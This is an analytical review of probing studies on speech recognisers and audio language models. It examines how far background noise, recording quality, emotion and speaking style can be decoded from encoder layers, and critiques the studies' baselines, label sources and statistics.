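An activation that rose with any added energy could be used to decode the noise level but not the type of noise. Whether speech is present matters mainly for hallucination, when a recogniser outputs text although nobody is speaking.

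The signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, compares the root-mean-square amplitudes (RMS) of speech and noise in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀ [ RMS(speech) / RMS(noise) ]

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise. At 0 dB the amplitudes are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has about three times the amplitude of the speech.

### The expectation that noise disappears

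A transcript should be the same with or without a fan running in the room, so researchers long expected a good speech recogniser to discard the fan noise while processing the speech. In *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) tested this by turning activations back into sound. For each layer of a recogniser, they trained a small network to rebuild the spectrogram one frame at a time, then listened to the result.

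One study compared speech recognisers trained on 100 hours of clean audiobook speech with others whose training also included noisy copies of that speech. A speaker verification system measured how much of the speaker's voice remained in the rebuilt speech. The table gives the system's equal error rates for a recogniser with four convolutional and five recurrent layers, where 50% is chance.

| Recogniser and input | First convolution | First recurrent layer | Third | Fifth |
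|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, clean speech | 4.5% | 16.2% | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Clean training, noise at 0 dB | 23.2% | 37.7% | 44.6% | 48.1% |
| Noisy training, clean speech | 4.4% | 16.5% | 30.0% | 48.1% |
| Noisy training, noise at 0 dB | 23.2% | 31.5% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

The first recurrent layer gives the fairest comparison because the two recognisers do equally well there on clean speech. Noise raises the error by 21.5 points for the recogniser trained on clean speech and by 15.0 points for the one trained on noisy speech. In an example with piano music, the piano is still visible in the spectrogram rebuilt from this layer of the clean-trained recogniser, but mostly gone from the noisy-trained recogniser's. Li and colleagues conclude that the first recurrent layers remove background noise.

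However, reconstructing a sound is much harder than identifying it. If the activations encoded that a piano was playing but not which notes, a probe could still detect the piano, but the reconstruction network could not recover the notes, and training to minimise average error would push it to leave them out. The recognisers were also weak by later standards, with word error rates of 22% to 31% on clean test speech, so their behaviour may not carry over to a model with thousands of times more training data.

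### Fifty sounds in Whisper

In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to challenge the expectation. They first confirmed that Whisper is robust to noise. When they mixed LibriSpeech recordings with everyday sounds at falling SNRs, its word error rate rose less than that of the other recognisers they tested.

In the next experiment, the frozen models processed the sounds without any speech. The sounds came from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes, such as sheep, church bells and clock ticks. A linear probe on each layer classified the recordings, and chance accuracy was 2%. Accuracy fell in the deeper layers of every other recogniser, as the older view predicts, but stayed high to the end of Whisper's encoder. A linear probe on the time average of Whisper's last layer reached 87.0%.

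The other models still retained information about the sounds. A linear probe on a learned mix of all layers scored 90.2% on Whisper, 82.2% on the largest HuBERT and 78.5% on a version of wav2vec 2.0 built for robustness. HuBERT was trained on clean audiobooks, so a model can make most of these sounds linearly decodable without noisy training data or much resistance to noise. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026) also found features for environmental noises in both Whisper and HuBERT, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Whisper differs most clearly from the others in its deepest layers.

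Gong and colleagues also used AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips with 527 possible labels, to test how much the readout matters. The AudioSet scores below are mean average precision (mAP) after training on the smaller, balanced training set.

| Frozen encoder and readout | ESC-50 accuracy | AudioSet mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, last layer, time average, linear | 87.0% | 20.6 |
| Whisper, mix of layers, time average, linear | 90.2% | 25.7 |
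| Whisper, mix of layers, Transformer over time | 91.0% | 32.1 |
| Whisper, Transformers over time and layers | 91.1% | 33.0 |
| HuBERT, mix of layers, time average, linear | 82.2% | 18.5 |
| HuBERT, Transformers over time and layers | 83.6% | 20.2 |

A linear probe on Whisper that uses one average over the whole clip scores 25.7 on AudioSet. Replacing it with a small Transformer that uses 25 successive slices of the clip raises the score to 32.1. On ESC-50, the same change adds less than a point. AudioSet clips are longer and often contain several sounds, and averaging weakens the brief ones.

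The larger readout's lead over the linear probe is not mainly due to its size. It has about 20 million parameters, compared with 0.7 million for the linear probe, but a much narrower version of the readout over time and layers has only 0.6 million and still scores 30.0. The linear probe also misses more information in Whisper than in HuBERT. The larger readout gains 7.3 points on Whisper and 1.7 on HuBERT, so Whisper's lead grows from 7.2 points to 12.8.

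### Does recognising a sound help Whisper resist it?

From these results, Gong and colleagues propose that Whisper first encodes the background sound and then transcribes the speech conditioned on the type of sound. Their main evidence is a comparison across the 50 sound classes. For each class, they compared the rise in Whisper's word error rate when the SNR fell from 20 to −10 dB with the class's F1 score from a linear probe on the last encoder layer.

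Whisper tended to be robust to the sounds that the probe recognised well. It was robust to hardly any sounds that the probe failed to recognise, but many sounds that the probe recognised still damaged the transcript. In *Under the Hood*, Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025) name sheep, clapping and a hand saw as sounds that are easy to recognise but still damage the transcript. Gong and colleagues attribute such cases to overlap between the noise and the speech, and conclude that the potential to recognise a sound is necessary but not sufficient for robustness to it.

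This correlation could have other causes. A high, steady whistle has a distinctive spectrum and leaves most of the speech untouched, so Whisper could easily recognise it and transcribe speech over it, even if neither ability relied on the other. Sounds that were common in Whisper's training data could also score well on both measures. The comparison between models has the same problem, because Whisper was trained on far more varied audio than the other models.

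A pattern in 50 data points is also weak evidence that something is "necessary". Each class has 40 recordings, so if a probe finds 80% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. A low F1 score shows only that a linear probe failed.

The largest gap in the argument is that the probe was never given speech and noise together. In a recording with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the noise has a tenth of the amplitude of the speech, and the encoder may represent it differently or much more faintly than when it is alone. Researchers could first train and test the same probe on mixtures. If it could still identify the sound, they could remove that information from the activations and check whether Whisper made more errors on noisy speech but not on clean speech, since only such an intervention can show that Whisper conditions its transcription on the background sound.

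Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Speech Foundation Models Not Learn About Speech?*, prompted whisper-large-v3 to choose among ten environmental sounds. Its F1 score was 4.6%, lower than random guessing would give if the classes were equally common. This result doesn't show whether Whisper uses information about the noise when it transcribes, because its decoder learned to transcribe and translate, not to answer questions.

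### Encoding noise without moving far

By one measure, noise changes Whisper's representation only slightly, although Gong and colleagues call it "noise-variant". Fréchet audio distance evaluates generated audio by comparing its embeddings with those of real audio. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) tested how strongly this distance reacts to damaged audio with different encoders. On a normalised scale, Whisper's sensitivity was 0.23 to added noise and 0.14 to reverberation, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for VGGish, a network for classifying sounds.

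The two findings are compatible because noise can be easy to decode even when the clean and noisy vectors are very close in cosine distance. Suppose a clip's average vector has length 1, and rain adds 0.1 in a direction at right angles to it. The cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the clean and rainy vectors is only 0.005. If clips vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 0.02, a boundary halfway between the clean and rainy means is 2.5 standard deviations from each, and a linear probe detects the rain with 99% accuracy.

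Models that resist background sounds don't necessarily resist every kind of disturbance. Gessinger and colleagues altered one consonant in each of 60 real and invented words, either adding noise to it or replacing it with noise or silence. A version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for transcription restored the damaged consonants better than Whisper. In both models, probes for how and where the mouth forms the consonant were affected least by added noise and most when noise replaced the consonant.

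Gong and colleagues claim only that a recogniser can be robust without being trained for noise invariance. They say their results don't count against such training, which they still consider practical for small datasets and self-supervised learning.

### What "clean" and "other" mean in LibriSpeech

Glazer and colleagues tested Whisper on speech rather than isolated sounds. They trained a probe to distinguish clean from noisy speech on LibriSpeech's "dev-clean" and "dev-other" parts, and tested it on "test-clean" and "test-other". They describe the "other" recordings as noisy or challenging. The probe's score rose from 58.4% at layer 0 to 90.0% at layer 27.

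In *Librispeech*, Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) ranked the corpus's speakers by the word error rate of a recogniser trained on readings from the Wall Street Journal, not by noise. They labelled roughly the half with lower error rates "clean" and the rest "other". They expected the "clean" speakers to have better recordings on average, but also accents closer to US English.

The label therefore belongs to a speaker and reflects how badly an older recogniser performed on that person's speech. A noisy room, a Scottish accent, fast reading or a theatrical style could each put someone in the "other" half. Accent is a serious alternative explanation because it too is linearly decodable in Whisper and becomes more so in the deeper layers. The 90.0% result shows that Whisper's encoder makes some information about difficult speakers accessible, but not how much of that information is about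 noise.

The small number of speakers also widens the margin of error. Panayotov and colleagues chose 40 speakers for "dev-clean". If each test part has about the same number, the 95% interval around 90.0% could extend nearly seven percentage points either way.

To test whether the probe responds to noise or mainly to accent, researchers could add noise at known levels to recordings from "test-clean" and track the probe's score for "other" without retraining the probe. The score should rise steadily as the SNR falls if the probe responds to noise, but change little at moderate noise levels if it responds mainly to accent.

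### The same speech with known sounds

That experiment borrows from a stronger design, in which researchers create the noisy recordings themselves. They take clean speech s and a noise recording n, and compute

x = s + g n, with g = RMS(s) / [ RMS(n) × 10^(SNR/20) ]

If the speech s and the noise n are equally loud, the noise gain g is 0.1 for an SNR of 20 dB and 1 for 0 dB. Every sentence appears with every type of noise and at every level, so a probe can't predict the label from the speaker, the words or the original microphone.

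The test set needs speech and noise recordings that were not used in training. For a probe that classifies the noise, the new noise must come from the same classes. For a probe that estimates the signal-to-noise ratio, researchers can hold out whole classes, for example by training on rain and traffic and testing on a vacuum cleaner. Otherwise the probe might learn a separate scale for each familiar noise.

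Adding noise to a speech clip makes it louder, so a probe could detect the noise from loudness alone. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the total power doubles, an increase of 3 dB. Setting all clips to the same loudness after mixing removes this difference. The SNR also depends on the period over which the noise is measured. If a click fills 0.6% of a clip, measuring its power over the whole clip instead of only while it sounds changes the SNR by 22 dB.

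Recent studies use parts of this design, often for other purposes. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) splits its data in an almost ideal way. It trains on LibriSpeech mixed with four of the five folds of ESC-50, at seven levels from −10 to 20 dB, and tests on different speech mixed with the fifth fold. But its MLP probe predicts phonemes. In the Base versions of HuBERT, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, phonetic information fell at every layer as the noise increased, and the upper layers kept the most of it. With new labels, the same mixtures would also work for probing the background sound or its level.

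*Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?* (2025) mixes speech by 104 people with 18 classes of sound in seven SNR conditions, but it tests audio language models' answers rather than their activations.

Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, did classify the noise in mixtures. They passed the output of a frozen Whisper encoder through a trained module that produces a vector q for each time step, then replaced q with Q(q), the nearest entry in a learned list of 1,024 vectors. Training pushed Q(q) towards the clean speech, and a classifier named the noise from the remainder:

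R = q − Q(q)

The classifier identified the noise type in 98.23% of validation recordings, which had new speakers but the same ten noise types as the training data. The classification loss also trained the module that produced q, so the result shows that trained nonlinear layers can extract the noise type from Whisper's output, but not whether a linear probe could.

With the added modules, the word error rate on speech with five unseen types of noise fell from 13.72% to 2.47%. Most of this improvement must come from adapting to the dataset rather than from handling noise, because unmodified Whisper had an error rate of 12.79% on the clean versions of the same recordings, so the noise had added less than one percentage point. An adapter without any noise separation already reached 3.78%.

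*Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models* (2025) measures how far activations in noise-removal networks depart from their clean versions. It concludes from an exploratory analysis that the sampling unit must be the speaker rather than the utterance. On that basis, mixing in more noises doesn't enlarge the sample, because it adds no speakers.

### Recording quality

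Speech quality depends on more than SNR, since a recording free of noise can still sound bad because of an echoing room or a poor telephone line. Ogg, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Speech Quality Assessment (S3QA)*, damaged clean speech with filters, reverberation, background noise and audio compression, often in combination. They averaged the last layer of WavLM Large over time and used the cosine distance between the clean and damaged versions to measure the damage.

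On English test speech, this distance had a rank correlation of −0.65 with SNR, −0.84 with a standard measure of intelligibility and 0.58 with Whisper's word error rate. A weaker correlation with SNR than with intelligibility is expected, since a clip with little noise could still have heavy reverberation.

Computing this distance requires the clean original. A probe would have only the damaged clip, and would have to distinguish a muffled microphone from a speaker with a soft voice. Ogg and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the distance from the damaged audio. On speech and noise from corpora not used in training, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The audio therefore contains enough information to judge quality without a reference. But the network took the waveform as input, so this result doesn't show that a linear probe could do the same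 from WavLM's activations.

### Noise during speech and noise in pauses

Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, separated the effects of noise during speech and noise during pauses, which a probe on averaged frames would mix together. They added sounds to the whole recording, only to the speech or only to the pauses, at levels from 80 to −5 dB. They measured the loss on four tasks for eight frozen encoders, using classifiers and recognisers trained on clean audio. They also measured drift, the cosine distance between the clean and noisy averages of the last layer, but left out one encoder whose distances were too small to be reliable.

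When the sound covered the whole recording, drift correlated strongly with task loss. The average rank correlation across seven sounds was 0.81 to 0.88, depending on the level. This relation could reverse when the sound was moved between speech and pauses. At 20 dB, continuous or nearly continuous sounds raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when they overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses, but they caused more drift in the pauses.

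Part of the reason is that the average gives every frame equal weight, while a recogniser depends mostly on the frames with speech. Drift also includes movement in every direction. When the average moves from e to e′, the score of a linear readout with weights w changes by w · (e′ − e), so even a large movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. Kovalev and Manocha offer this as a possible explanation but do not measure the directions.

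Averaging only over speech frames reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even when the noise was only in the pauses, the encoder spread its effect through time into the speech frames. In the median case, the average over these untouched frames moved 0.28 times as far as the average over all frames.

Very faint sounds caused drift. For scale, Kovalev and Manocha measured the distance between two recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence in the same style. On the five self-supervised encoders, steady noise in the pauses caused that much drift at 24 to 34 dB below the recording's own background, where its amplitude was less than a thousandth of the speech's. On the two Whisper encoders, the noise had to be louder, but was still 4 to 18 dB below the background.

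A probe might therefore separate "clean" from "noisy" recordings using noise too faint to affect a transcript. Reporting probe accuracy and word error rate at each SNR would show whether this happens. The pause results also raise a problem for Whisper-AT, because a sound without speech resembles noise in a pause, whereas noise harms transcription mainly when it overlaps the words.

Emotion recognition depended less on whether the noise fell during speech or in pauses. At 20 dB, noise during speech did more damage in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. Emotion recognition was also unusually sensitive to noise. The most harmful recorded sound lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points on every encoder when it was about as loud as the corpus's own background noise.

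## Emotion and speaking style

An emotion probe's score depends partly on how people label the recordings. Labeling emotion requires judgment because researchers can't set the amount of anger in a voice exactly, as they can with the level of noise they mix into speech.

### What the label records

In an acted corpus, the emotion label is usually the emotion the actor was told to express. In other corpora, it is the emotion listeners judged they heard. Neither label records what the speaker felt. Most corpora use categories such as anger and sadness, but some use scales such as valence (unpleasant to pleasant) or arousal (calm to excited). For a scale, a linear probe predicts a number instead of a class.

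Turning emotion ratings into categories loses information. CMU-MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos, has intensity ratings for six emotions. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only the strongest emotion, so a clip rated 0.5 for anger and 0.4 for sadness would count as anger.

In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) compared the emotions speakers were asked to perform with the emotions listeners heard. In the Italian corpus Emozionalmente, 431 speakers performed seven emotions on request, and five listeners judged each of the 6,902 clips. Individual listeners named the requested emotion 66.4% of the time. The most common of the five answers matched it for 79.1% of clips, ranging from 67% for fear to 92% for neutral speech. Listeners confused fear and sadness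 most often.

Giordano and colleagues then trained small probes on frozen HuBERT, WavLM and XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, and tested them on new speakers. Averaged over the seven emotions, the best probe recovered 82.5% of the instructed emotions but only 74.6% of the listeners' majority labels. Accuracy on the majority label was 92.3% when all five listeners agreed and 48.4% when the vote was tied and a fixed rule chose the winner. Picking at random between the two leading emotions would be about as accurate on the ties.

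The best probe also matched the instruction slightly more often than the listeners' majority. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples from this corpus, and it may have used habits of amateur acting that listeners ignore. This result isn't evidence of a linear code for emotion, because even the probe that Giordano and colleagues call "linear" has a nonlinear hidden layer.

### Words, voices and corpora that reveal the label

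In some corpora, the words themselves reveal the emotion. Each sentence in eNTERFACE'05 was written to express a particular emotion, and speakers in CMU-MOSEI often say that they loved or hated something. An encoder that represents words well could then score highly on emotion without representing tone of voice. Words can also influence the emotion that human annotators perceive, so *InstructTTS* (2023) asked its annotators to disregard what the speaker said.

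Researchers usually have actors read the same sentences in every emotion, so that the words reveal little about which emotion is being expressed. In CREMA-D, for example, 91 actors perform six emotions using only twelve sentences.

If every actor performs every emotion equally often, the speaker's identity doesn't predict the label either. It can still help a probe. Suppose Anna speaks at 60 decibels when calm and 70 when angry, and Ben at 70 when calm and 80 when angry. A clip at 70 decibels could be either. If another activation is 1 for Ben and 0 for Anna, a linear probe can compute

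score = loudness − 10 × (Ben) − 65

which is +5 for both angry voices and −5 for both calm ones. For a new speaker, the probe has no correction to apply.

*AudioFM* (2026) uses different actors for training and testing on CREMA-D. Its main test on TESS instead uses different words, with the corpus's only two speakers appearing in both sets. The TESS score therefore measures how well the probe classifies emotion in new words spoken by voices from the training data.

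### A corpus that is mostly neutral

At each model's best layer, the MLP probes of Chiu and colleagues identified the emotion in 89.0% to 95.5% of test clips. Ji, Zuo and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, described in *TextrolSpeech*, by joining two large corpora of read speech to five emotional ones, and labelled all the read speech "neutral". The probes could therefore score well partly by recognising which corpus a clip came from.

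Chiu and colleagues put the emotional corpora at 16% of the data, while Ji and colleagues count 42,909 emotional clips out of 236,220, or 18.2%. The other 82% to 84% of the clips are neutral simply because of the corpus they come from. The emotional corpora also contain neutral speech. *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025) describes one of them, ESD, as having ten English speakers who read 350 sentences in five styles, including neutral. That would add 3,500 neutral clips, or 1.5% of the dataset. A classifier that always answered "neutral" would probably score 82% to 86%.

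The validation set has the same mix of corpora as the training set, so its scores allow a rough estimate of the probes' accuracy on emotional speech. If 16% of the clips come from emotional corpora and a probe labels all the read speech correctly, an overall accuracy of 92% means it labels half of the emotional clips correctly (84 + 16 × 0.5 = 92).

| Networks | Validation accuracy | Implied accuracy on the emotional corpora |
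|---|---|---|
| Six Base encoders | 91.4–92.8% | 46–55% |
| Five larger encoders | 94.1–95.6% | 63–73% |
| Five speaker verification networks | 89.7–94.4% | 36–65% |

Any mistakes on the read speech would raise the estimates in the last column. The estimates are well above chance for eight categories, so the probes did decode something related to emotion. But the training data included the same speakers, and a probe can use a familiar voice or microphone to identify which corpus a clip comes from. The best verification network, trained to recognise people across different recordings, did better than all six Base encoders. It may retain some information about emotion, or it may be good at distinguishing the corpora.

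The test set is a weaker basis for comparison. Ji and colleagues drew its 200 clips at random and don't report how many carry each label. A random draw would include about 32 to 36 clips from the emotional corpora, but 25 or 45 would not be surprising, and the baseline would change with that number. The difference between the lowest result, 89.0%, and the highest, 95.5%, is only 13 clips. Ji and colleagues also trained their own emotion classifier, which reached 85%. If they tested it on the same mix of clips, the classifier did hardly better than always answering "neutral".

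Chiu and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent emotion best. The peaks fall between layers 9 and 17 in the 24-layer models, but one 12-layer model peaks near the end, at layer 11. Testing only on the emotional corpora, with new speakers and a score that counts every emotion equally, would show whether the pattern holds for emotion itself.

### Linear and nonlinear classifiers in eight languages

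D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers on nine datasets in eight languages to avoid mixing corpora in *Using Large Speech Models for Feature Extraction in Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*. Their linear classifier projects each frame of the encoder's last layer to 256 numbers, averages over time and applies a second linear step. This is equivalent to a linear probe on the average frame, because there is no nonlinear step between the two linear ones. The nonlinear version adds hidden layers before and after averaging. The third version feeds a learned mix of all encoder layers into the nonlinear classifier. The table gives macro F1 averaged over the nine datasets.

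| Frozen encoder | Linear, last layer | Nonlinear, last layer | Nonlinear, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 47.9% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 12.1% | 12.9% | 57.5% |
| XLS-R | 5.4% | 5.9% | 40.9% |
| Whisper Small, English only | 58.2% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Whisper Small | 60.9% | 54.9% | 45.1% |
| Whisper Medium | 60.7% | 55.6% | 38.0% |

The 5.4% for XLS-R is close to the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer. With K equally common classes, such a classifier has a macro F1 of 2 / [K(K + 1)], or 3.6% for seven classes, 6.7% for five and 10% for four. The average over the class counts of these nine datasets is 5.3%, so the XLS-R classifiers had apparently learned almost nothing. The model's last layer may hold little accessible information about emotion, but a training failure is just as plausible, since D'Asaro and colleagues don't report rescaling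 the activations.

Training probably explains the Whisper results too. D'Asaro and colleagues suggest that complex classifiers lose information, but the nonlinear classifier could closely approximate the linear one, and the mix of layers could put all its weight on the last layer. A drop from 60.7% to 38.0% means training didn't find these solutions, which is unsurprising when most of the datasets have fewer than 1,000 clips. The results show that Whisper's last layer supports a good linear classifier, but not that emotion is missing from its earlier layers.

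Kadyrov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech*, trained linear and MLP probes on each layer separately and found that emotion could be decoded best from the middle layers. They used a different corpus and a version of Whisper adapted to Kazakh, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

Results on the two French corpora suggest that words account for some of Whisper's success. Whisper Medium scored 95.2% on Oréau but 55.0% on CaFE, which is in Canadian French. CaFE's twelve actors all read the same six sentences. D'Asaro and colleagues describe Oréau's speakers as voicing 10 to 13 utterances for the emotions, which leaves open whether each emotion had its own sentences. If it did, an encoder trained to transcribe French could identify the emotion from the text. The English-only version of Whisper Small scored 82.3%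 on Oréau and the multilingual version scored 92.7%, which fits this explanation. But the corpora also differ in speakers and acting, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

D'Asaro and colleagues report speaker-independent tests with 10% of each dataset held out. These two conditions can't both hold exactly for the Greek corpus, where each of five actors supplies about 20% of the clips, or for the Italian corpus EMOVO and the Egyptian corpus, which have six actors each. However they resolved this, the test sets for these corpora can contain very few new speakers. The reported spread over three training runs is sometimes as small as 0.3 points, but it doesn't cover the uncertainty from having so few actors.

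### Television dialogue

Scores are much lower on MELD, a corpus of lines from the television series *Friends*. Waheed and colleagues used it to test seven-class emotion recognition. On the encoder layers of one large model, a small neural network reached a macro F1 of 19% to 26%, and a classifier that labels each clip using its five nearest neighbors reached 12% to 18%. Random guessing scored 11.3%. In the same experiments, the network exceeded 93% on environmental sounds and 99% on detecting whether a clip had more than one speaker.

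Waheed and colleagues conclude that speech models have difficulty capturing emotional subtleties, but the problem could instead lie in the labels. Emotion in MELD depends heavily on delivery and context, and people may also find a single line ambiguous without the preceding conversation. Asking listeners to label the same isolated clips from sound alone would give a fairer upper limit for the models' performance.

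The paper's comparison of the encoder with a simple description of the spectrum is inconclusive because the columns in its table appear to be out of order. The table gives the spectrum 60.0% and 75.3% on emotion, far more than any encoder layer, but only 15.7% and 20.8% on detecting fake speech, a two-way task where guessing scores about 40%. If 15.7% and 20.8% are actually the emotion scores, the encoder's advantage over the spectrum is very small.

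### The same sentences in seven styles

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, controlled the words more strictly. They used seven of the speaking styles in Expresso: default, enunciated, confused, happy, sad, laughing and whispered. Speakers read each sentence in every style, so the text can't predict the label. They averaged each layer over time, rescaled the activations and trained a regularised linear probe on three of the four speakers, then tested it on the fourth, holding out each speaker in turn.

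For Whisper-large-v2, accuracy started at 50% or 51% (the paper gives both), compared with 14.3% for chance. It rose to 78.1% at layer 15 and 83.5% at layer 24, then fell to 81.6% by the end. Koduru and colleagues call the rise monotonic despite this small decline in their figures. Accuracy for the encoders of three audio language models, which pass a speech encoder's output to a language model, peaked at similar levels, from 82.0% to 85.3%.

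Whisper therefore makes speaking style more accessible as it processes the audio, though its training rewards only the transcript and related targets. This evidence is stronger than the TextrolSpeech scores because it comes from held-out speakers and crossed sentences. Its main weakness is the small number of speakers. With four results, a 95% interval extends about 1.6 times their standard deviation either way. If accuracy had a standard deviation of five points between speakers, the interval would extend eight points either way, which is too wide to rank the four encoders but narrow enough to confirm the rise.

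Of the seven styles, only happy and sad are standard emotion categories, with confused a borderline case. Whispering changes the sound of speech so much that it should be easy to detect. The 83.5% average could hide poor accuracy on emotion, since a probe would also reach it with perfect accuracy on the other five styles and about 42% on happy and sad. Koduru and colleagues don't report probe accuracy for each style, so the result supports a claim about speaking style more than one about emotion.

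They also don't say whether the average over time included Whisper's padding. If it did, the average would reveal clip length, and enunciated sentences probably take longer to say.

To check whether linear probes missed anything, Koduru and colleagues trained MLP probes with 256 hidden units at 19 layers across the four models. The MLPs scored one point lower than the linear probes on average, ranging from 4.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher. These results don't justify their inference that the linear probes were close to the limit of what anyone could decode. An MLP with enough data should at least match a linear probe, so the lower scores suggest that the MLPs overfitted the three training speakers. Both kinds of probe also received the same averages, so neither could use information that averaging had removed.

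### From the encoder to the answer

Koduru and colleagues traced the style information beyond the encoder. In two of the audio language models, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, a small module called a projector converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model needs. Chroma has a separate language model for reasoning, followed by a "backbone" and a final decoder that produce speech. The table shows linear probe accuracy at stages along each model, and how often the model described the tone correctly.

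| Model | Encoder peak | Projector | Start of the later layers | Middle | End | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 78.4% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Chroma | 85.3% | none | 57.2% | 79.9% | 59.5% | 22.6% |

Koduru and colleagues find that the projector reorganises style information without removing it. For Qwen2-Audio, simple algebra predicts much of this. Its projector turns x into Ax + a, and a linear probe on the result computes

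W(Ax + a) + b = (WA)x + (Wa + b)

which is itself a linear probe on x. A linear projector can therefore never make a property linearly decodable that wasn't before. It can remove one only if A discards some directions, and A maps 1,280 numbers to 4,096, which leaves room to keep them all. The loss of 3.5 points probably comes from comparing the projector with the encoder's best layer instead of its last, and from the penalty on the probe's weights.

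Chroma's recovery is harder to explain. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the backbone reconstructs style from context after the language model has lost it, but the words can't provide that context because each sentence occurs in all seven styles. By the data processing inequality, the style information behind the 79.9% score must have entered the backbone. It may have been in a form that neither probe could read, at positions left out of the average, or in another input. The 79.9% score also contradicts the claim that the probes were near the limit, because the linear and MLP probes scored only 57.2% and 55.7% at the start of the backbone.

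They base the claim that style collapses in Chroma's language model on centered kernel alignment (CKA). For two styles, CKA compares how the sentences relate to one another in each. If X holds the vectors for the happy versions and Y those for the whispered versions, with each column's mean subtracted, it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Koduru and colleagues read a value near 1 as similar representations of the two styles. However, subtracting the means removes any constant difference between the styles. If whispering added the same vector to every sentence, CKA would be exactly 1 and a linear probe could still separate the styles perfectly. Whisper's CKA of 0.92 to 1.00 is therefore no puzzle beside a probe accuracy of 83.5%, and Chroma's high values don't show that style has disappeared.

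The table also shows that style is easier to decode from the last layer of Qwen2-Audio than from that of Qwen2.5-Omni, yet Qwen2.5-Omni describes style correctly almost three times as often. Good probe accuracy, even at the last layer, evidently doesn't ensure that a model will mention the property when asked.

### How the answers were scored

The size of the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers depends on how the answers are scored. Koduru and colleagues asked each model to report what the person was saying and briefly describe the tone, then used a list of keywords to convert the reply into a category.

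| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.2% | 66.6% | 28.6% |
| Enunciated | 46.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% |
| Confused | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Happy | 13.6% | 44.0% | 19.4% |
| Sad | 3.8% | 30.4% | 1.7% |
| Laughing | 17.4% | 85.1% | 51.2% |
| Whispered | 1.2% | 93.9% | 14.8% |

The list has no category for "enunciated", but all three models score well above zero on that style, so another category must have counted as correct, most likely "neutral". If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would be right on two of the seven styles and score 28.6%, more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma. The 14.3% that Koduru and colleagues use as chance is therefore too low.

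Only the first match on the list counts, which can turn good answers into errors. "Happy, laughing" is scored as happy even if the clip is from the laughing set, and "calm, whispering" is scored as neutral. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which shows some sensitivity to the voice but scores zero. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the seven categories. Letting the models choose from the same seven options, with an example of each, would make the comparison fairer, but it might not close the gap for Qwen2-Audio, whose answers hardly varied with style.

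### Do the answers follow the words or the voice?

Koduru and colleagues measured this with a leakage ratio. Let t be the tone the model names, x the sentence and e the speaking style. NMI is mutual information rescaled to between 0 and 1.

leakage ratio = NMI(t, x) / [NMI(t, x) + NMI(t, e)]

A ratio near 1 is meant to show that the answer depends on the words, and a ratio near 0 that it depends on the voice. The sentences were later grouped by vocabulary into seven clusters, to match the number of styles.

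| Model | NMI with sentence | NMI with style | Leakage ratio | Ratio with seven clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.234 | 0.006 | 0.977 | 0.787 |
| Chroma | 0.254 | 0.047 | 0.844 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.140 | 0.374 | 0.272 | 0.020 |

The first version is heavily biased towards 1. If each sentence had only one clip, the sentence would always determine the model's answer, even if the model answered at random. Expresso has only about nine clips per sentence, since the reported percentages imply at least 1,176 different sentences among 10,634 clips. For unrelated properties with a and b possible values, mutual information estimated from N clips averages roughly (a − 1)(b − 1) / 2N. The false contribution from sentences is therefore nearly 200 times that from styles. Even after rescaling, random answers would give a leakage ratio of about 0.98, as high as Qwen2-Audio's.

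Koduru and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say that the clustered version preserves the order of the models and the size of the gaps between them. It does preserve the order, but Chroma falls from 0.844 to 0.318, which would put its answers closer to the voice than to the words. Sentences with similar vocabulary can also express different emotions, so the clustered version probably understates the influence of the text. Shuffling the sentence labels and subtracting the NMI that remains would correct the bias without clustering.

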